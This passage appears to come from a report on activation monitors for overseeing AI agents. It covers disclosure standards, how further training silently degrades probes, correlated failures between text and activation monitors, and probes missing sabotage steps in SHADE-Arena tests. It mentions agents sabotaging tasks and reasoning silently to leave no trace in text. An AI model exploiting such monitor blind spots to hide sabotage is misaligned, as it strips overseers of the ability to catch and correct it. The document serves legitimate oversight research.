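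A developer that relies on activation monitors should report which layers and token positions they read, the training data, the alarm threshold and the kinds of cases the monitors miss. A claim that a company monitors "layer 30 for errors" is hard to evaluate without the token position, because the useful signal may appear at a single token. The developer should also name the model version, since the results may no longer hold after further training.

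Suppose a probe reads a signal that separates bad cases from good ones by three standard deviations. At a 5% false positive rate, it catches 91% of the bad cases. Now suppose further training rotates the signal's direction by 60 degrees, but the probe still reads the original direction. Because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half, the separation falls to 1.5 standard deviations and the catch rate falls to 44%. The AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.86, so a developer that reported AUROC alone could make an outdated probe look usable. Repeating the placement procedure after each round of training would catch the problem.

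### How far to rely on such monitors

The case for relying on activation monitors is that the alternatives are getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Reading activations requires little computation, can happen before the model acts, and doesn't depend on the model writing down its reasoning. Running activation monitors now lets researchers compare their results with written reasoning while that reasoning is still useful. If overseers wait until the monitors are reliable, there may be little informative text left for comparison.

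Nobody knows how often these monitors miss serious misbehaviour outside tests, which is a reason for caution. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 (quoted by Henry) that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. Results have improved since then, but the best probe in Hollinsworth and colleagues' SHADE-Arena tests still missed more than a third of sabotage steps at a 1% false-positive rate.

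How much an activation monitor adds also depends on whether it misses the same bad runs as other monitors. Suppose a text monitor misses 40% of bad runs and an activation monitor misses 30%. If their failures are independent, only 12% of bad runs get past both. If the text monitor misses every run that the activation monitor misses, 30% get past both, and the text monitor adds nothing. Failures should be fairly independent when a model reasons silently, because the evidence is missing from the text but still in the layers, and shared when the model acts out of habit.

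The evidence currently favours using activation monitors alongside other oversight methods. An alarm is a good reason to pause an agent or send its work to a stronger check, even if such alarms are often false. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that it is safe to remove a sandbox or stop reading the agent's actions, particularly when the developer has tested the monitor only on misbehaviour that researchers deliberately produced.
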